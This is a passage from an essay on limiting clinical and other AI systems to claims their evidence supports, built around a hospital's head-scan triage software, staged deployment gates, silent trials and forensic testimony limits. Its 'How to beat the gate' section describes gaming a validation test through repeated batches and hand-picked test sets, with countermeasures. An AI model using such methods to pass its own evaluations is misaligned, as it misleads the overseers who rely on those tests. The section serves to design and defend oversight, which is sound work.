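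Testing the agent takes fewer staff. The hospital could have it write 300 notes from varied worklists and have people check them for any sentence that presents a rank as a diagnosis. If they find none, the hospital can be 95% confident that the agent makes this error in fewer than 1% of notes. That could still affect up to one patient in 100, and the result applies only to that version of the agent and similar worklists.

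The test should also place some scans with bleeds near the bottom of the list. Radiologists who have learned to trust the order may read those scans too quickly, as if "18th of 20" meant "clear". The hospital can measure this by showing the same scans to other radiologists in random order and comparing how many bleeds each group misses. If the ranked list causes more misses, removing scores and colours hasn't solved the problem, and the hospital may have to hide each scan's rank until the radiologist has recorded a reading.

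## How can deployment gates grant stronger claims in stages?

The hospital's ranking-only screen fits the evidence the hospital has now. If it later collects evidence for a stronger statement, someone has to decide when the software may show that statement. A deployment gate is a checkpoint where a system must meet stated evidence requirements before it is put to a new use or makes a stronger claim. AI developers already use gates, but mostly to control who may use a system rather than what it may say.

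### Gates on access

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text, so at first it released only a version with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, while it watched for misuse. The delay limited how capable a model people could download but not what any version could assert, so even the smallest could state an invented fact as flatly as a true one.

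Current releases control access more finely. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited group of organisations got the model first, and paying customers were due to follow within days. OpenAI restricted the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

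In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* shows how a deployment gate can open in stages. The public could use that version to find software vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) keeps the two names and describes larger programmes for vetting organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

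These gates depend on the user and the topic. A vetted biologist gets answers that the public doesn't, but the vetting doesn't show that the answers are right. With a gate on claims, every radiologist at the hospital would see the same screen, and the statements allowed on it would depend on tests of those statements.

### Labels and silent trials

Diagnostics has had something like gates on claims for decades. Under American rules, a laboratory test still in the research phase must carry the label "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." A test that a company is trying out in a study must be labeled as for investigational use only, with its performance characteristics not established. Some investigational tests are exempt from most of the rules for device studies, but only if nobody uses the result for diagnosis without confirming it by an established method.

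A label can't stop a laboratory from using a research product on patients. A silent trial avoids that problem by running the software on real cases as they arrive and recording its answers without showing them to anyone treating the patients.

Hospitals have good reason to run such a trial, because a system can look better on old data than it does on new patients. *Artificial intelligence–based ECG as a triage tool for acute myocardial infarction* pools studies of AI that reads heart traces for signs of a heart attack. The positive predictive value was 80.2% in studies of past records and 47.7% in studies that followed new patients. These were different studies with wide margins of error, so the gap doesn't show how far any one system declined. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* follows a single system that looks for side effects of cancer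 immunotherapy in clinical notes. It did worse on 884 notes in a three-month silent trial than it had on past records.

The NHS trial of Google's mammography AI was also silent. It covered 9,266 screening cases at two London services in the winter of 2023–24. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the researchers had set a threshold for each service using older mammograms, and reviewed each one after about two weeks. They wanted the AI to recall at most 2 percentage points more women for further tests than the first human reader did. They also wanted it to send fewer than 2.5 times the usual number of cases to arbitration, where a panel settles disagreements between readers.

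| Share of women recalled | Service 1: AI | Service 1: first reader | Service 2: AI | Service 2: first reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| New threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The AUROC was 0.98 on both the old and the new mammograms, so it gave no warning. The new threshold brought the first service to the 2-point limit, but the second was still more than 5 points above its human readers. A gate with that limit would have let the AI make recall decisions at the first service but not the second.

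Newer X-ray machines may partly explain the jump in recalls. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer machine and 6.3% of those from an older one by the same maker. Human readers had also changed their habits since 2016. The researchers relied on recall rates because they didn't yet know which women had cancer. A jump in recalls justifies checking a system, but only follow-up can show whether the extra recalls were wrong. Screening found 73 cancers during the trial, and the researchers estimate that judging accuracy in any one subgroup takes 150 to 200 cancers.

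A silent trial also leaves some claims untested. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that such a trial can't directly show whether software reduces pathologists' workload, because they never see the output. The hospital's own silent trial could therefore support "scan A ranks above scan B" but not "this list gets bleeds read sooner". *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on how hospitals deploy and oversee AI, reports that healthcare has no formal guidance for silent trials, so the hospital would also have to set its own pass marks.

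### Clearance and change control plans

FDA clearance is a gate on claims too. After clearance, a predetermined change control plan lets the maker update the device without a new application. The plan contains the intended changes, the test method and pass criteria for each, and an assessment of the risks. For example, it could let the maker adjust the threshold for a new scanner once the software reaches a stated sensitivity and specificity on that scanner's images.

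The FDA expects such changes to keep the device within its intended use, so a plan can't turn triage software into diagnostic software. The plan only lets the model change under a fixed claim, but the hospital needs a gate that allows stronger claims for an unchanged model.

### Li's licensing framework

Li offers a general rule for when a claim may get stronger. Evidence *E* licenses claim *C*, written *E* ⊩ *C*, if

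the support that *E* gives *C* covers what *C* requires

The support a claim requires depends on the field, and the support it has depends on both the field and the method of evaluation. Neither is a single number. Support can include how direct a test was, whether it was independent of the system's makers, whether anyone reproduced it, and what failures it found. The vendor's AUROC does not provide the local threshold or the count of wrong answers needed to support the claim "this scan shows a bleed."

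Li calls the shortfall the claim–evidence gap. For a dashboard, a hospital could score the support a claim requires and the support it has, then subtract the second from the first. If the claim needs 5 points and the evidence scores 2, the gap is 3. A positive gap is "epistemic debt", which the hospital can remove by collecting evidence or by weakening or narrowing the claim. The points depend on the hospital's own scoring, and Li warns against mistaking them for a universal measure of evidence.

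A further step, which Li calls claim calibration (unrelated to matching probabilities to frequencies), finds a replacement for an overstated claim. It considers the draft claim and every weaker version, discards those the evidence doesn't license, and keeps the strongest that remain. There may be several, because sometimes neither of two claims is stronger than the other. The step may never strengthen a claim, and the result must state the test conditions.

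The step might change "this scan shows a bleed" to "this scan may show a bleed". It wouldn't return "scan A ranks above scan B", because a ranking isn't a weaker version of a diagnosis. The hospital therefore has to approve each kind of claim separately.

Li also wants every licensed claim to appear beside a stronger one that the evidence doesn't license. One of Li's examples is Google's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that proposes research ideas. It suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, and some of them worked against cancer cells in the laboratory. The licensed claim is that selected candidates were active in particular cell lines, and the stronger, unlicensed claim listed beside it is that Co-Scientist discovered a clinically validated treatment.

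### One label, two meanings

Li's framework includes a ladder of claims from L0 to L6. Cheng's *Clinically credible MRI radiogenomics in adult-type diffuse gliomas* (2026) uses the same labels for AI that predicts a brain tumour's molecular features from MRI scans, but defines the levels differently.

| Level | Li: what the evidence supports | Cheng: what researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A plausible hypothesis | An association, with no test of prediction |
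| L1 | Support from a model or simulation | Prediction on data from the same source |
| L2 | Support from a controlled experiment | Prediction on independent data |
| L3 | Support from independent data or another laboratory | Calibration in the population under study |
| L4 | A cause that holds up under intervention | Added value over a credible alternative |
| L5 | A regularity across many conditions | Effect on decisions, modelled or live |
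| L6 | Practical use, such as a drug | Use in a clinical process, with monitoring |

Li's L3 requires independent data or another laboratory, while Cheng's L3 is about calibration, so "L3 evidence" is ambiguous unless the speaker says which scale it refers to.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe Brain Researcher, an AI system that analyses brain scans, in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*. The system gives each claim a verdict instead of a level: accepted, qualified, revised, blocked, rejected or deferred. It marks a claim as qualified, with conditions attached, if the result holds under only some of the permitted analyses. It blocked a finding about cultural differences in brain activity from counting as confirmed, partly because each group had only six to eight entries, well below the recommended 17.

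Both ladders are still proposals. Li reports no empirical test of the framework. Cheng sorted the studies without a second reviewer and warns against treating the levels as a fixed order of development. *ResearchLoop* (2026) describes a similar scheme, in which an AI may state a claim assertively only if the evidence, scope and audit status match. The paper doesn't claim that the scheme improves research.

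Chen and colleagues mainly tested parts of Brain Researcher other than its verdicts. Seven language models chose a correct tool on their first attempt 93.6% of the time with the system and 23.3% without it, but this doesn't show whether the verdicts prevent overclaiming. Their most relevant test used 60 prepared cases, 16 of them invalid. The system accepted none of the invalid cases, but a sample that small can't rule out that it would wrongly accept up to 19% of such cases.

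They had also assembled those cases after fixing a failure. In a study of schizophrenia, an agent had counted every statistically significant result as support for a hypothesis, even if the difference was in the wrong direction. The automated review didn't flag the error, and a person found it by reading the code and the outputs.

### A gate for the hospital's score

The hospital could grant its head-scan software permissions in four stages, with a paired non-claim for each.

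| Stage | What it may print | Evidence needed | Still not licensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | "2nd of 20 scans waiting" | A silent trial in which local bleeds mostly rank above clear scans | "The top scan shows a bleed" |
| Category at one site | "This scan shows a bleed", above a locked threshold | 29 consecutive positive answers, all correct | "The other scans are clear" |
| Probabilities at that site | "About 70 of every 100 scans with this score show a bleed" | Fresh scans on which stated and observed frequencies match at each level | The same figure for a new scanner |
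| Other sites | Only what tests at the new site support | The same tests, repeated there | A stronger claim based on the first site's record |

Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, use the term "claim ceilings" for similar limits on recruitment software. They stress that making a stronger claim requires new evidence, not a more persuasive interpretation of an old score.

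The second and third stages could come in either order. Twenty-nine correct positive answers don't support any particular percentage, and a hospital with well-calibrated probabilities could use them to choose a threshold. But validating probabilities takes more data. To check the 70% figure to within about 5 points either way, the hospital needs roughly 320 scans that were given that figure.

### Why 29 correct answers are enough and 28 are not

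Suppose the hospital wants at least 90% of positive answers to be correct. If the true share is *p* and the answers are independent, the chance that *n* in a row are all correct is *pⁿ*. For a system at exactly 90%, that gives:

0.9²⁸ = 5.2%

0.9²⁹ = 4.7%

A system with a positive predictive value of 90% or below has less than a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 29 correct answers out of 29. If the test has only 28 answers, a system at 90% has more than a 5% chance of getting them all right. When all *n* answers are correct, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the positive predictive value is the *p* at which *pⁿ* = 0.05, which is 90.2% for 29 answers and 89.9% for 28.

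One wrong answer raises the required number to 46, the smallest *n* for which a system at 90% would make no more than one error less than 5% of the time:

0.9ⁿ + *n* × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

| Errors allowed | Positive answers needed | Chance of passing if 95% are truly correct | Chance of passing if 99% are truly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 75% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 98% |

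Even a good system, one that is right 95% of the time, usually fails the shortest test. A longer test is fairer, but the hospital has to choose the length before it starts. If it planned for 29 answers but extended the test to 46 after seeing one error, a system that is right 90% of the time would have a 7.2% chance of passing instead of less than 5%.

The calculation also depends on how the hospital collects the answers:

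- They are consecutive positive answers on the hospital's ordinary patients, with none left out.
- Each comes from a different patient, so that one unusual case can't count several times.
- The software version, threshold, scanners and mix of patients stay the same during the test and afterwards.
- Experts judge each scan without seeing the software's answer, and a scan they can't settle counts as an error.

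At the old threshold of 70, fewer than half of the positive answers were right, so the software would fail the test almost at once. The hospital would first have to choose a much higher threshold, which would make positive answers rare. If the software gives a positive answer on 1% of scans, the test takes about 2,900 scans. If 2% of patients have a bleed, the software then misses at least half of the bleeds even when every positive answer is right. Passing the test therefore can't justify letting the software call the remaining scans "clear".

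### How to beat the gate

Repeated testing is the easiest way. If a vendor submits ten separate batches of 29 positive answers from a system whose positive answers are right exactly 90% of the time, there is a 38% chance that at least one batch passes. The chance is the same if ten hospitals each run the test once and the vendor advertises only the successes. If the hospital keeps testing until it sees 29 correct answers in a row, such a system will get there after about 200 positive answers on average.

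The hospital can guard against this by fixing the start date, the length and the number of attempts in advance. Brain Researcher has a tool for this, which Chen and colleagues call a commitment card. It records the question, the permitted analyses and the criteria for success before the analysis runs. A digital fingerprint reveals any later change to the plan.

Hand-picking the test set can do even more damage. Suppose the software flags 40% of bleeds and 1% of clear scans. Only 45% of its positive answers are right where 2% of patients have a bleed. That rises to 98% on a test set with equal numbers of bleeds and clear scans, and the software would pass the 29-answer test about half the time. Leaving out difficult cases, such as patients who recently had brain surgery, would improve its chances further.

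### Sign-off, downgrades and updates

The vendor can propose a threshold, but it shouldn't choose the test scans or judge the answers. Radiologists who can't see the software's output should decide which scans show a bleed, and a statistician outside the project should check the count. The hospital's clinical safety committee then grants or refuses the permission. NHS hospitals have used a similar route for software that prioritises chest X-rays. According to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, governance teams approved a silent evaluation, whose results then informed the software's settings and safety documents.

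The committee should be able to withhold permissions but not grant any that the evidence doesn't support. A hospital committee could refuse one even after a perfect test, perhaps because radiologists misread the screen. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) applies the same principle to a panel of language models that rates how ready an AI project is for use. Known weaknesses cap the rating, and the chief reviewer may lower it but never raise it above the cap.

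Any radiologist on duty should be able to return the software to ranking only, and restoring the stronger claim should take a new test. Some downgrades should be automatic:

- **Too many errors.** Radiologists find 10 or more wrong answers in a batch of 50 positives. At a true positive predictive value of 90%, this happens in about 2.5% of batches. At 75%, it happens in about 84%.
- **A change in the number of positives.** The share of scans that get a positive answer leaves the range that the hospital saw in the silent trial.
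- **New equipment.** The hospital installs a scanner or changes how it takes the images.
- **No checking.** Nobody has compared positive answers with the radiologists' findings for a month.

A new version of the model should start with no permissions, not even for ranking. The hospital can check the ranking quickly by running the new version on stored scans. It needs fresh scans to check the categorical claim, because the developers may have used the stored ones to tune the update.

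Even a small update to a model can invalidate its decision threshold. *Multidimensional neuropsychological heterogeneity in obstructive sleep apnea* describes a model that predicts depressive symptoms in people with sleep apnoea. In 135 patients at a Chinese hospital, its AUROC was 0.809, but it wrongly flagged half of the patients without such symptoms. The researchers concluded that the data supported using the model only to rank patients. They then recalibrated it on the same patients by shifting all its probabilities. Their average squared error fell by half and the ranking stayed the same, but the model now flagged all 135 patients.

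## Should a system validated only for ranking be barred from categorical claims?

The sleep apnoea researchers limited their own model to ranking. A hospital or regulator could impose the same limit on every system validated only for ranking. The case for doing so depends on who has to justify a categorical claim about a person, and on what happens to patients while the software is barred from making such claims.

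### What the bar would cover

The bar would stop a system from telling anyone that a particular case belongs to a class if its tests support only ranking claims for the users and cases at hand. For the hospital's head-scan software, that rules out "this scan shows a bleed", "this scan is clear" and any red border that readers take to mean "bleed". The software could still print "2nd of 20 scans waiting", and engineers could still test thresholds. The bar wouldn't affect the retinopathy software IDx-DR, because its trial tested the result the software reports.

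The hospital could lift the bar for one statement at a time. Before printing "this scan shows a bleed", it would need a locked threshold and a count on fresh local scans that meets a standard set in advance, such as 29 correct positive answers out of 29. The bar would allow "read this scan now", because that instruction makes sense even if most such scans turn out to be clear. An instruction that makes sense only if the diagnosis is right, such as "prepare for surgery", would count as a categorical claim.

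### Four policies for one score

Suppose 2% of the hospital's scans show a bleed. At a threshold of 70, the software flags 80% of the bleeds and 10% of the clear scans, although the hospital hasn't measured these rates yet. Out of 1,000 scans, it flags 114, and 16 of those show a bleed.

| Policy | What the doctor sees | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Flat bar | A place in the list, until the hospital has the evidence for more | On a quiet night, the screen may show only "1st of 1" |
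| Bar with an override | The same, unless a trained radiologist switches on "bleed" | Training doesn't supply the missing error count |
| Categories with error rates | "Flagged. About 14 of every 100 flagged scans show a bleed." | Someone has to count the errors first |
| Liability afterwards | "Bleed" on all 114 scans | 98 of the labels are wrong, and nobody pays until someone proves harm |

It is hard to find a use for an override that allows categorical claims. A radiologist who has seen blood on the scan can report a bleed without the software, and one who hasn't read the scan knows no better than anyone else what a score above 70 means. Overrides are more useful for actions, such as moving a patient up the list because he has just collapsed.

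Stating error rates is only a limited alternative to barring categorical claims, because a vendor that has tested only how its system ranks scans has no error rate to state. A hospital that has counted the errors has information beyond the ranking. Its count supports the sentence about flagged scans, but at 14 in 100 it doesn't support the categorical claim "bleed".

Liability works best where people can see the mistake. A radiologist who opens a scan labelled "bleed" and finds nothing can report the error within minutes. But Mukundan and colleagues point out that employers mostly observe the performance of people they hired. If software wrongly labels an applicant a poor prospect and the employer rejects them, neither side learns how the applicant would have performed, so such labels could do harm for years without leading to a lawsuit.

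### What a speaker needs before asserting something

Philosophers disagree about when a person may properly assert something. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, list four competing rules, known as norms of assertion. These rules give different results for the 114 flagged scans if the flag is the speaker's only evidence.

| Norm | You may say "this scan shows a bleed" only if | Result for the 114 scans |
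|---|---|---|
| Truth | It does show one | Proper for 16, but nobody knows which |
| Belief | You believe it | Proper for all 114 if you trust the software completely |
| Justification | You have good enough reason to believe it | Proper for none, because only 14% show a bleed |
| Knowledge | You know it | Proper for none |

Barring such a system from categorical claims enforces something like the justification norm, which permits only assertions backed by adequate evidence. A hospital can check the evidence for the software before it prints anything, but can't check whether a diagnosis is true until someone has read the scan. The belief norm, which permits people to assert whatever they believe, would let a doctor who trusts the software repeat all 98 mistakes.

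Language models may lean towards the belief norm. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which can be true but sounds absurd as an assertion. The models mostly recognised the absurdity, but accepted such sentences far more often when the speaker was only reading aloud from a worksheet, so they could distinguish asserting something from merely saying the words. When a fictional speaker had evidence for one thing but believed the opposite, the models had her assert what she believed. Although these experiments were about invented speakers, not the models' own reports, they are a reason to enforce a claim limit in ordinary code instead of relying on a model to judge what it may assert.

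Some philosophers deny that a language model can assert anything, in which case these norms wouldn't apply to it directly. Williams and Bayne note, in favour of chatbot assertion, that developers tune chatbots to give informative answers and that chatbots can defend a statement or withdraw it when challenged. The objections are that chatbots may lack understanding, beliefs, intentions and a sense of what their listeners think.

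Another objection, from Butlin and Viebahn, is that an asserter must have something to lose when people stop believing it. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting bad readings. After enough complaints it cleans and recalibrates itself, but losing credibility isn't bad for it. Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters", somewhat like a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about their day.

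In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that today's models can't assert at all, because assertion depends on a speaker's regard for what the listener wants to know, which language models lack. They may be more like reliable clocks, which people can learn from even though clocks don't assert anything.

The hospital owes a justification whichever view is right. If the software can assert things, the hospital chose to let it address doctors. If it is more like a clock, the hospital installed it and has to make sure it is right. The software may also be a proxy that speaks for the hospital. Williams and Bayne discuss an example from Green and Michel, in which a police department endorses the output of an AI system that issues traffic fines. They object that a general-purpose chatbot usually has nobody endorsing its output. A hospital's worklist does, because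 someone at the vendor or the hospital approved the word "bleed". And if software has nothing to lose, an organisation has to bear the penalty for its unsupported claims.

### The duty to substantiate a claim about a person

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because an AI system gave her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the neural network and explains that programmers trained it to reproduce the scores human assessors had given past customers, but she still doesn't know what makes 550 a measure of her creditworthiness.

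Mukundan and colleagues would make the bank justify that reading of the score. They start from a 2017 judgment in which India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right and connected it to dignity and autonomy. Under the judgment, the state may interfere with privacy only if it has a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and if the interference is proportionate. Mukundan and colleagues extend this reasoning to inferences:

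1. An institution can treat people badly because of what it infers about them, even if all its records are accurate. A right to correct the records doesn't help them.
2. The institution defends the treatment by pointing to what it claims to know about the person. If that claim lacks support, so does the link between the treatment and its purpose.
3. A benefit that depends on the claim should therefore count only as far as the evidence supports the claim.
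4. The institution has to supply the evidence. A rejected applicant shouldn't have to prove that they are diligent.

This goes well beyond what the court decided, and Mukundan and colleagues want to apply it to private companies as well as the state. But the underlying argument doesn't depend on Indian law. An institution that uses a claim to justify how it treats someone is better placed to test that claim than that person is.

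To put the duty into practice, they propose a Validity Case, a reasoned account of the evidence for each claim that affects someone's treatment. It answers seven questions, which the hospital could currently answer like this for "this scan shows a bleed":

| Question | The hospital's answer |
|---|---|
| What claim will support the decision? | There is blood on this scan, so a surgeon should come |
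| Do the observations support that meaning? | Only partly: scans with bleeds mostly score higher, but nobody knows what a given score means |
| What could undermine the inference? | The software may be responding to old surgery or to the type of scanner |
| Why does the evidence apply here? | Nobody has shown that it does, because the errors at this hospital are uncounted |
| What reliance is justified? | Reading the scan sooner |
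| Who must answer a challenge? | The vendor for the score, and the hospital for how it uses it |
| When must reliance change? | When the software, the scanners or the mix of patients changes |

What the institution must do next depends on the assessor's finding. If a claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reword or withdraw it. If the claim is meaningful but the evidence is too weak, as with "this scan shows a bleed", the institution must collect more evidence, narrow the claim's use or stop relying on it. If the evidence supports only a limited use, such as deciding which scans to read first, only that use may go ahead. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution must suspend use of the claim and reconsider past decisions that relied on it.

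The Validity Case would usually lead to the same result as the bar, but it is less mechanical. Mukundan and colleagues reject any universal accuracy threshold and want assessors to consider how serious and reversible the errors are and what the alternatives would be. The drawback is that two assessors could disagree about the same evidence. Mukundan and colleagues list consistency among the things that still need testing, and they warn that a completed template provides no assurance by itself.

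### When someone has to act anyway

A complete ban on categorical claims works worst when there is nothing to rank. If only one scan is waiting at 3 a.m., ranking it first is accurate but doesn't help, even if its score is 99. A junior doctor still has to decide whether to wake a radiologist, and probably knows less about the software than the people who withheld a categorical label.

A longer list leaves the doctor with a similar problem. Lowering the threshold from 70 to 50, for example, would more than double the number of flagged scans. A doctor who decides how far down the list to go is in effect choosing a threshold without knowing the consequences.

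The hospital can avoid this by choosing the threshold itself and attaching it to an action. Acting on a flag is worthwhile if

*p* / (1 − *p*) > harm of a false alarm / harm of a miss

where *p* is the share of flagged scans that show a bleed. If *p* is 14%, the left side is about 0.16, so acting is worthwhile if a miss is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm. That is certainly true if a false alarm costs a radiologist five minutes. It may not be true if acting means surgery. The same flag can therefore justify "read this scan now" even though "this scan shows a bleed" would be wrong 86% of the time.

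This solution requires a value for *p*, which a system tested only for ranking doesn't have. Until the hospital has counted its own errors, it must choose between a threshold from somewhere else and the doctor's guess. Borrowed thresholds sometimes work well, but one cancer model classified every normal sample in a new group as a tumour. A cautious borrowed threshold isn't good enough for a diagnosis, but it is probably better than nothing for a prompt that takes up five minutes, as long as the hospital starts counting the results on the first night.

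A category with known errors can also tell a doctor more than a rank. A doctor can weigh "about 14 of every 100 flagged scans show a bleed" against the patient's symptoms, but can't do the same with "2nd of 20". This is a good reason to count errors, but printing "bleed" would hide the result. Three forensic laboratory managers interviewed for *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science* likewise thought categories could hide uncertainty. They also worried that jurors would misread probabilities or rely on them too heavily, so a hospital should test how its staff understand the count.

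The legal scholar David Kaye defends some categorical statements as rounding, because scientists often speak of very likely propositions as if they had proved them. The Department of Justice's *Possible Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2020), a letter to a committee that drafts court rules, quotes this argument. Rounding is reasonable at 99%, but it would also turn a 14% chance of a bleed into "no bleed".

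A randomised trial could challenge the bar more seriously by finding that patients did better when the screen printed "bleed". Mukundan and colleagues point out that such a trial would support the tested combination of software, doctors and workflow, not each diagnosis the software made. The hospital could then repeat the trial with the message "read this scan now". If more patients still survived with "bleed", the bar would be hard to defend to the people it harmed.

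Some decisions can be made from a ranking alone. Suppose a clinic has 50 scanning slots a week and 400 patients waiting. It can scan the 50 patients the system ranks highest, so its capacity sets the cutoff. If 60 of the 400 are ill, at least 10 of them will have to wait, and if only 5 are ill, at least 45 of the scans will find nothing. Whether a patient is in the top 50 therefore doesn't establish whether they are ill.

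The clinic still needs evidence that the ranking works on its own patients, because a low rank can delay someone's diagnosis. It also can't decide from the ranking whether to pay for a 51st slot. Many decisions have no fixed capacity. Police don't have a set number of arrests to make, so ranking first in a face search is never enough to decide whether to arrest someone.

### Limits on forensic testimony

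American courts and prosecutors have argued for years over similar limits for human experts. Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases to judge whether a particular gun fired them. A 2016 White House science report, quoted in The Intercept's *FBI and DOJ Vow to Continue Using Junk Science* (2016), concluded that methods like this need empirical evidence of validity and that "nothing can substitute for it".

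The Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports* on firearms (2023) allows the department's own examiners to conclude that two marks came from the same source, that they came from different sources, or that the comparison is inconclusive. Examiners may not claim 100% certainty or a zero error rate, or say that they have excluded every other gun. They also may not state a probability without relevant data, or cite the number of examinations they have done as a direct measure of accuracy. The department's 2018 document on fingerprints sets similar limits.

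These rules limit what examiners may add to a categorical conclusion but still allow the conclusion itself. The department defines "source identification" as the opinion that the chance of two different sources is "so small that it is negligible". An examiner without data can't say "one in a million" but can give a verdict that means much the same. Cole (2018), in *Forensics, Justice, and the Case for Science-Based Decision Making*, accused the department of ignoring scientific best practice when it released an earlier set of these documents.

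In its 2020 letter, the department asked the committee to postpone any change to Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, while it assessed how well its own limits worked. It argued that "source identification" is an opinion based on skill and experience, unlike the older term "match", which implied that the marks were unique. The committee amended the rule despite the request. *Judging Firearms Evidence and the Rule 702 Amendments* (Garrett, Scurich and colleagues, 2023) attributes the changes to the committee's growing concern that courts weren't properly vetting scientific evidence in criminal cases.

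Prosecutors have also used the department's limits to argue against stricter ones. In *U.S. v. Green* (2024), the defence wanted tighter limits on a firearms expert's testimony, and the government asked the court to apply the department's language instead. An AI vendor that wrote its own claim limits could similarly cite them to argue against stricter limits from a regulator.

Some judges have imposed stricter wording. One allowed an expert to say at most that the gun "cannot be excluded" as the source, according to *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024). Others have accepted "consistent with", which Garrett, Scurich and Faigman (2025), in *Ineffectiveness of the “Consistent with” Judicial Limitation on Forensic Firearm Identification Testimony*, tested on mock jurors. Stetson University's *Words Count* (2025) reports the results:

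| The examiner's wording | Mock jurors who voted guilty |
|---|---|
| "Identified" the gun | 47.3% |
| Marks "consistent with" the gun | 47.6% |
| "Cannot exclude" the gun | 32.7% |

The experiment can't show which share of guilty votes was right, but it shows that using a phrase lawyers consider weaker may not change how people respond. A hospital that replaced "bleed" with "consistent with a bleed" might likewise see no difference.

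In July 2025, an Illinois judge relied partly on this research in *State v. Kimberley* and barred the identification opinion entirely. The prosecution could still present evidence that the cartridge cases were all .40 calibre. As with back-off in language models, the jury lost some detail, but nobody had to guess how jurors would interpret a softened opinion. A second opinion can also help. In *The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination Testimony*, mock jurors returned significantly fewer guilty verdicts when the defence called its own expert.

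There is little public evidence on whether Department of Justice examiners obey the department's limits on testimony. The department's *Testimony Monitoring Framework* (2024) requires its laboratories to check testimony against the approved language. Each laboratory may use "any documented criteria or metric they deem appropriate", and the framework doesn't require them to publish the results. Even so, this is more than FBI hair examiners once had. They worked without written standards for explaining results in court until 2012, according to TheBlaze's *DOJ, FBI Acknowledge Flawed Testimony From Unit Over Two Decades* (2015).

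Firearms examiners have also been encouraged to resist court-ordered limits on their claims. The Daily Beast's *Why a High-Ranking FBI Attorney Is Pushing ‘Unbelievable’ Junk Science on Guns* describes a memo to examiners that treated some court-ordered wording as perjury. The Texas Forensic Science Commission called the advice "irredeemably faulty". Claim limits should be easier to enforce on software, because a hospital can block unapproved sentences and search all the software's past output.

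### The Workado order

Workado sold a tool that labels text as written by a human or by AI, and advertised it as more than 98% accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, challenged that figure. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the model behind the tool had been trained to classify only academic writing, while Workado's users submitted marketing copy. On AI-generated text that wasn't academic, the model was right about 53% of the time.

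Workado settled with the Federal Trade Commission, whose commissioners approved the final order 3 to 0. The company may still advertise how well a detector works if the claim isn't misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. Under the proposed terms, it must also describe that evidence on its website within a day, and most of the obligations last 20 years. This is close to the bar proposed for the hospital, because Workado can't make a claim until it has evidence that fits it, and results for academic essays don't count as evidence about marketing copy.

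The order is narrower than the hospital's bar because it covers what Workado claims about its product. The FTC's summary describes nothing that would stop the tool from labelling a particular essay "AI-written". The order also came after customers had used the product. Workado has to email eligible customers about the settlement, but the summary doesn't mention notice to writers whose work the tool misjudged, so they may never find out why an editor turned them down.

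The evidence requirements are also vague. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), expects regulators to ask about a model's testing and training, but notes that the standards are still developing. A hospital can be more specific by stating the threshold, the patient group and the number of correct answers it requires.

### How strict the bar should be

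Barring categorical claims is a sound default for the hospital. It keeps an unsupported diagnosis off the screen, and prompts such as "read this scan now" can recover most of the warnings that would otherwise be lost. In other settings, how strict the bar should be depends on the consequences of a mistake and who can catch it.

| Use | If the system is wrong | Who can check in time | Sensible rule |
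|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting email | A real message lands in the spam folder | The recipient, at any time | Allow "spam" |
| Reading head scans at night | A radiologist spends five minutes on a clear scan | The radiologist, if the prompt is to read it | Allow "read now", but not "bleed" |
| Rejecting job applicants | Someone loses a job and may not learn why | Often nobody | Bar the label, with no override |
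| Searching for a suspect's face | Police may jail an innocent person for months | Detectives with independent evidence | Bar "match", and allow no arrest on the result alone |

When the stakes are higher, as when a missed bleed can kill, a hospital should accept more false alarms from a system that flags cases for review, but demand more evidence before the system gives a surgeon a diagnosis. Mistakes that people can easily undo need fewer safeguards. If an email program misfiles a message, the user can move it back, and these corrections can be used to measure the program's error rate. An innocent person who spends five months in jail cannot get that time back.

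Time pressure makes a quick warning more valuable but leaves less time to check it. The FDA's 2026 guidance reflects concern about the lack of time to check, since it relaxed the treatment of some single recommendations but not of urgent ones. In an emergency, the hospital should therefore print the shortest useful instruction and leave out the diagnosis.

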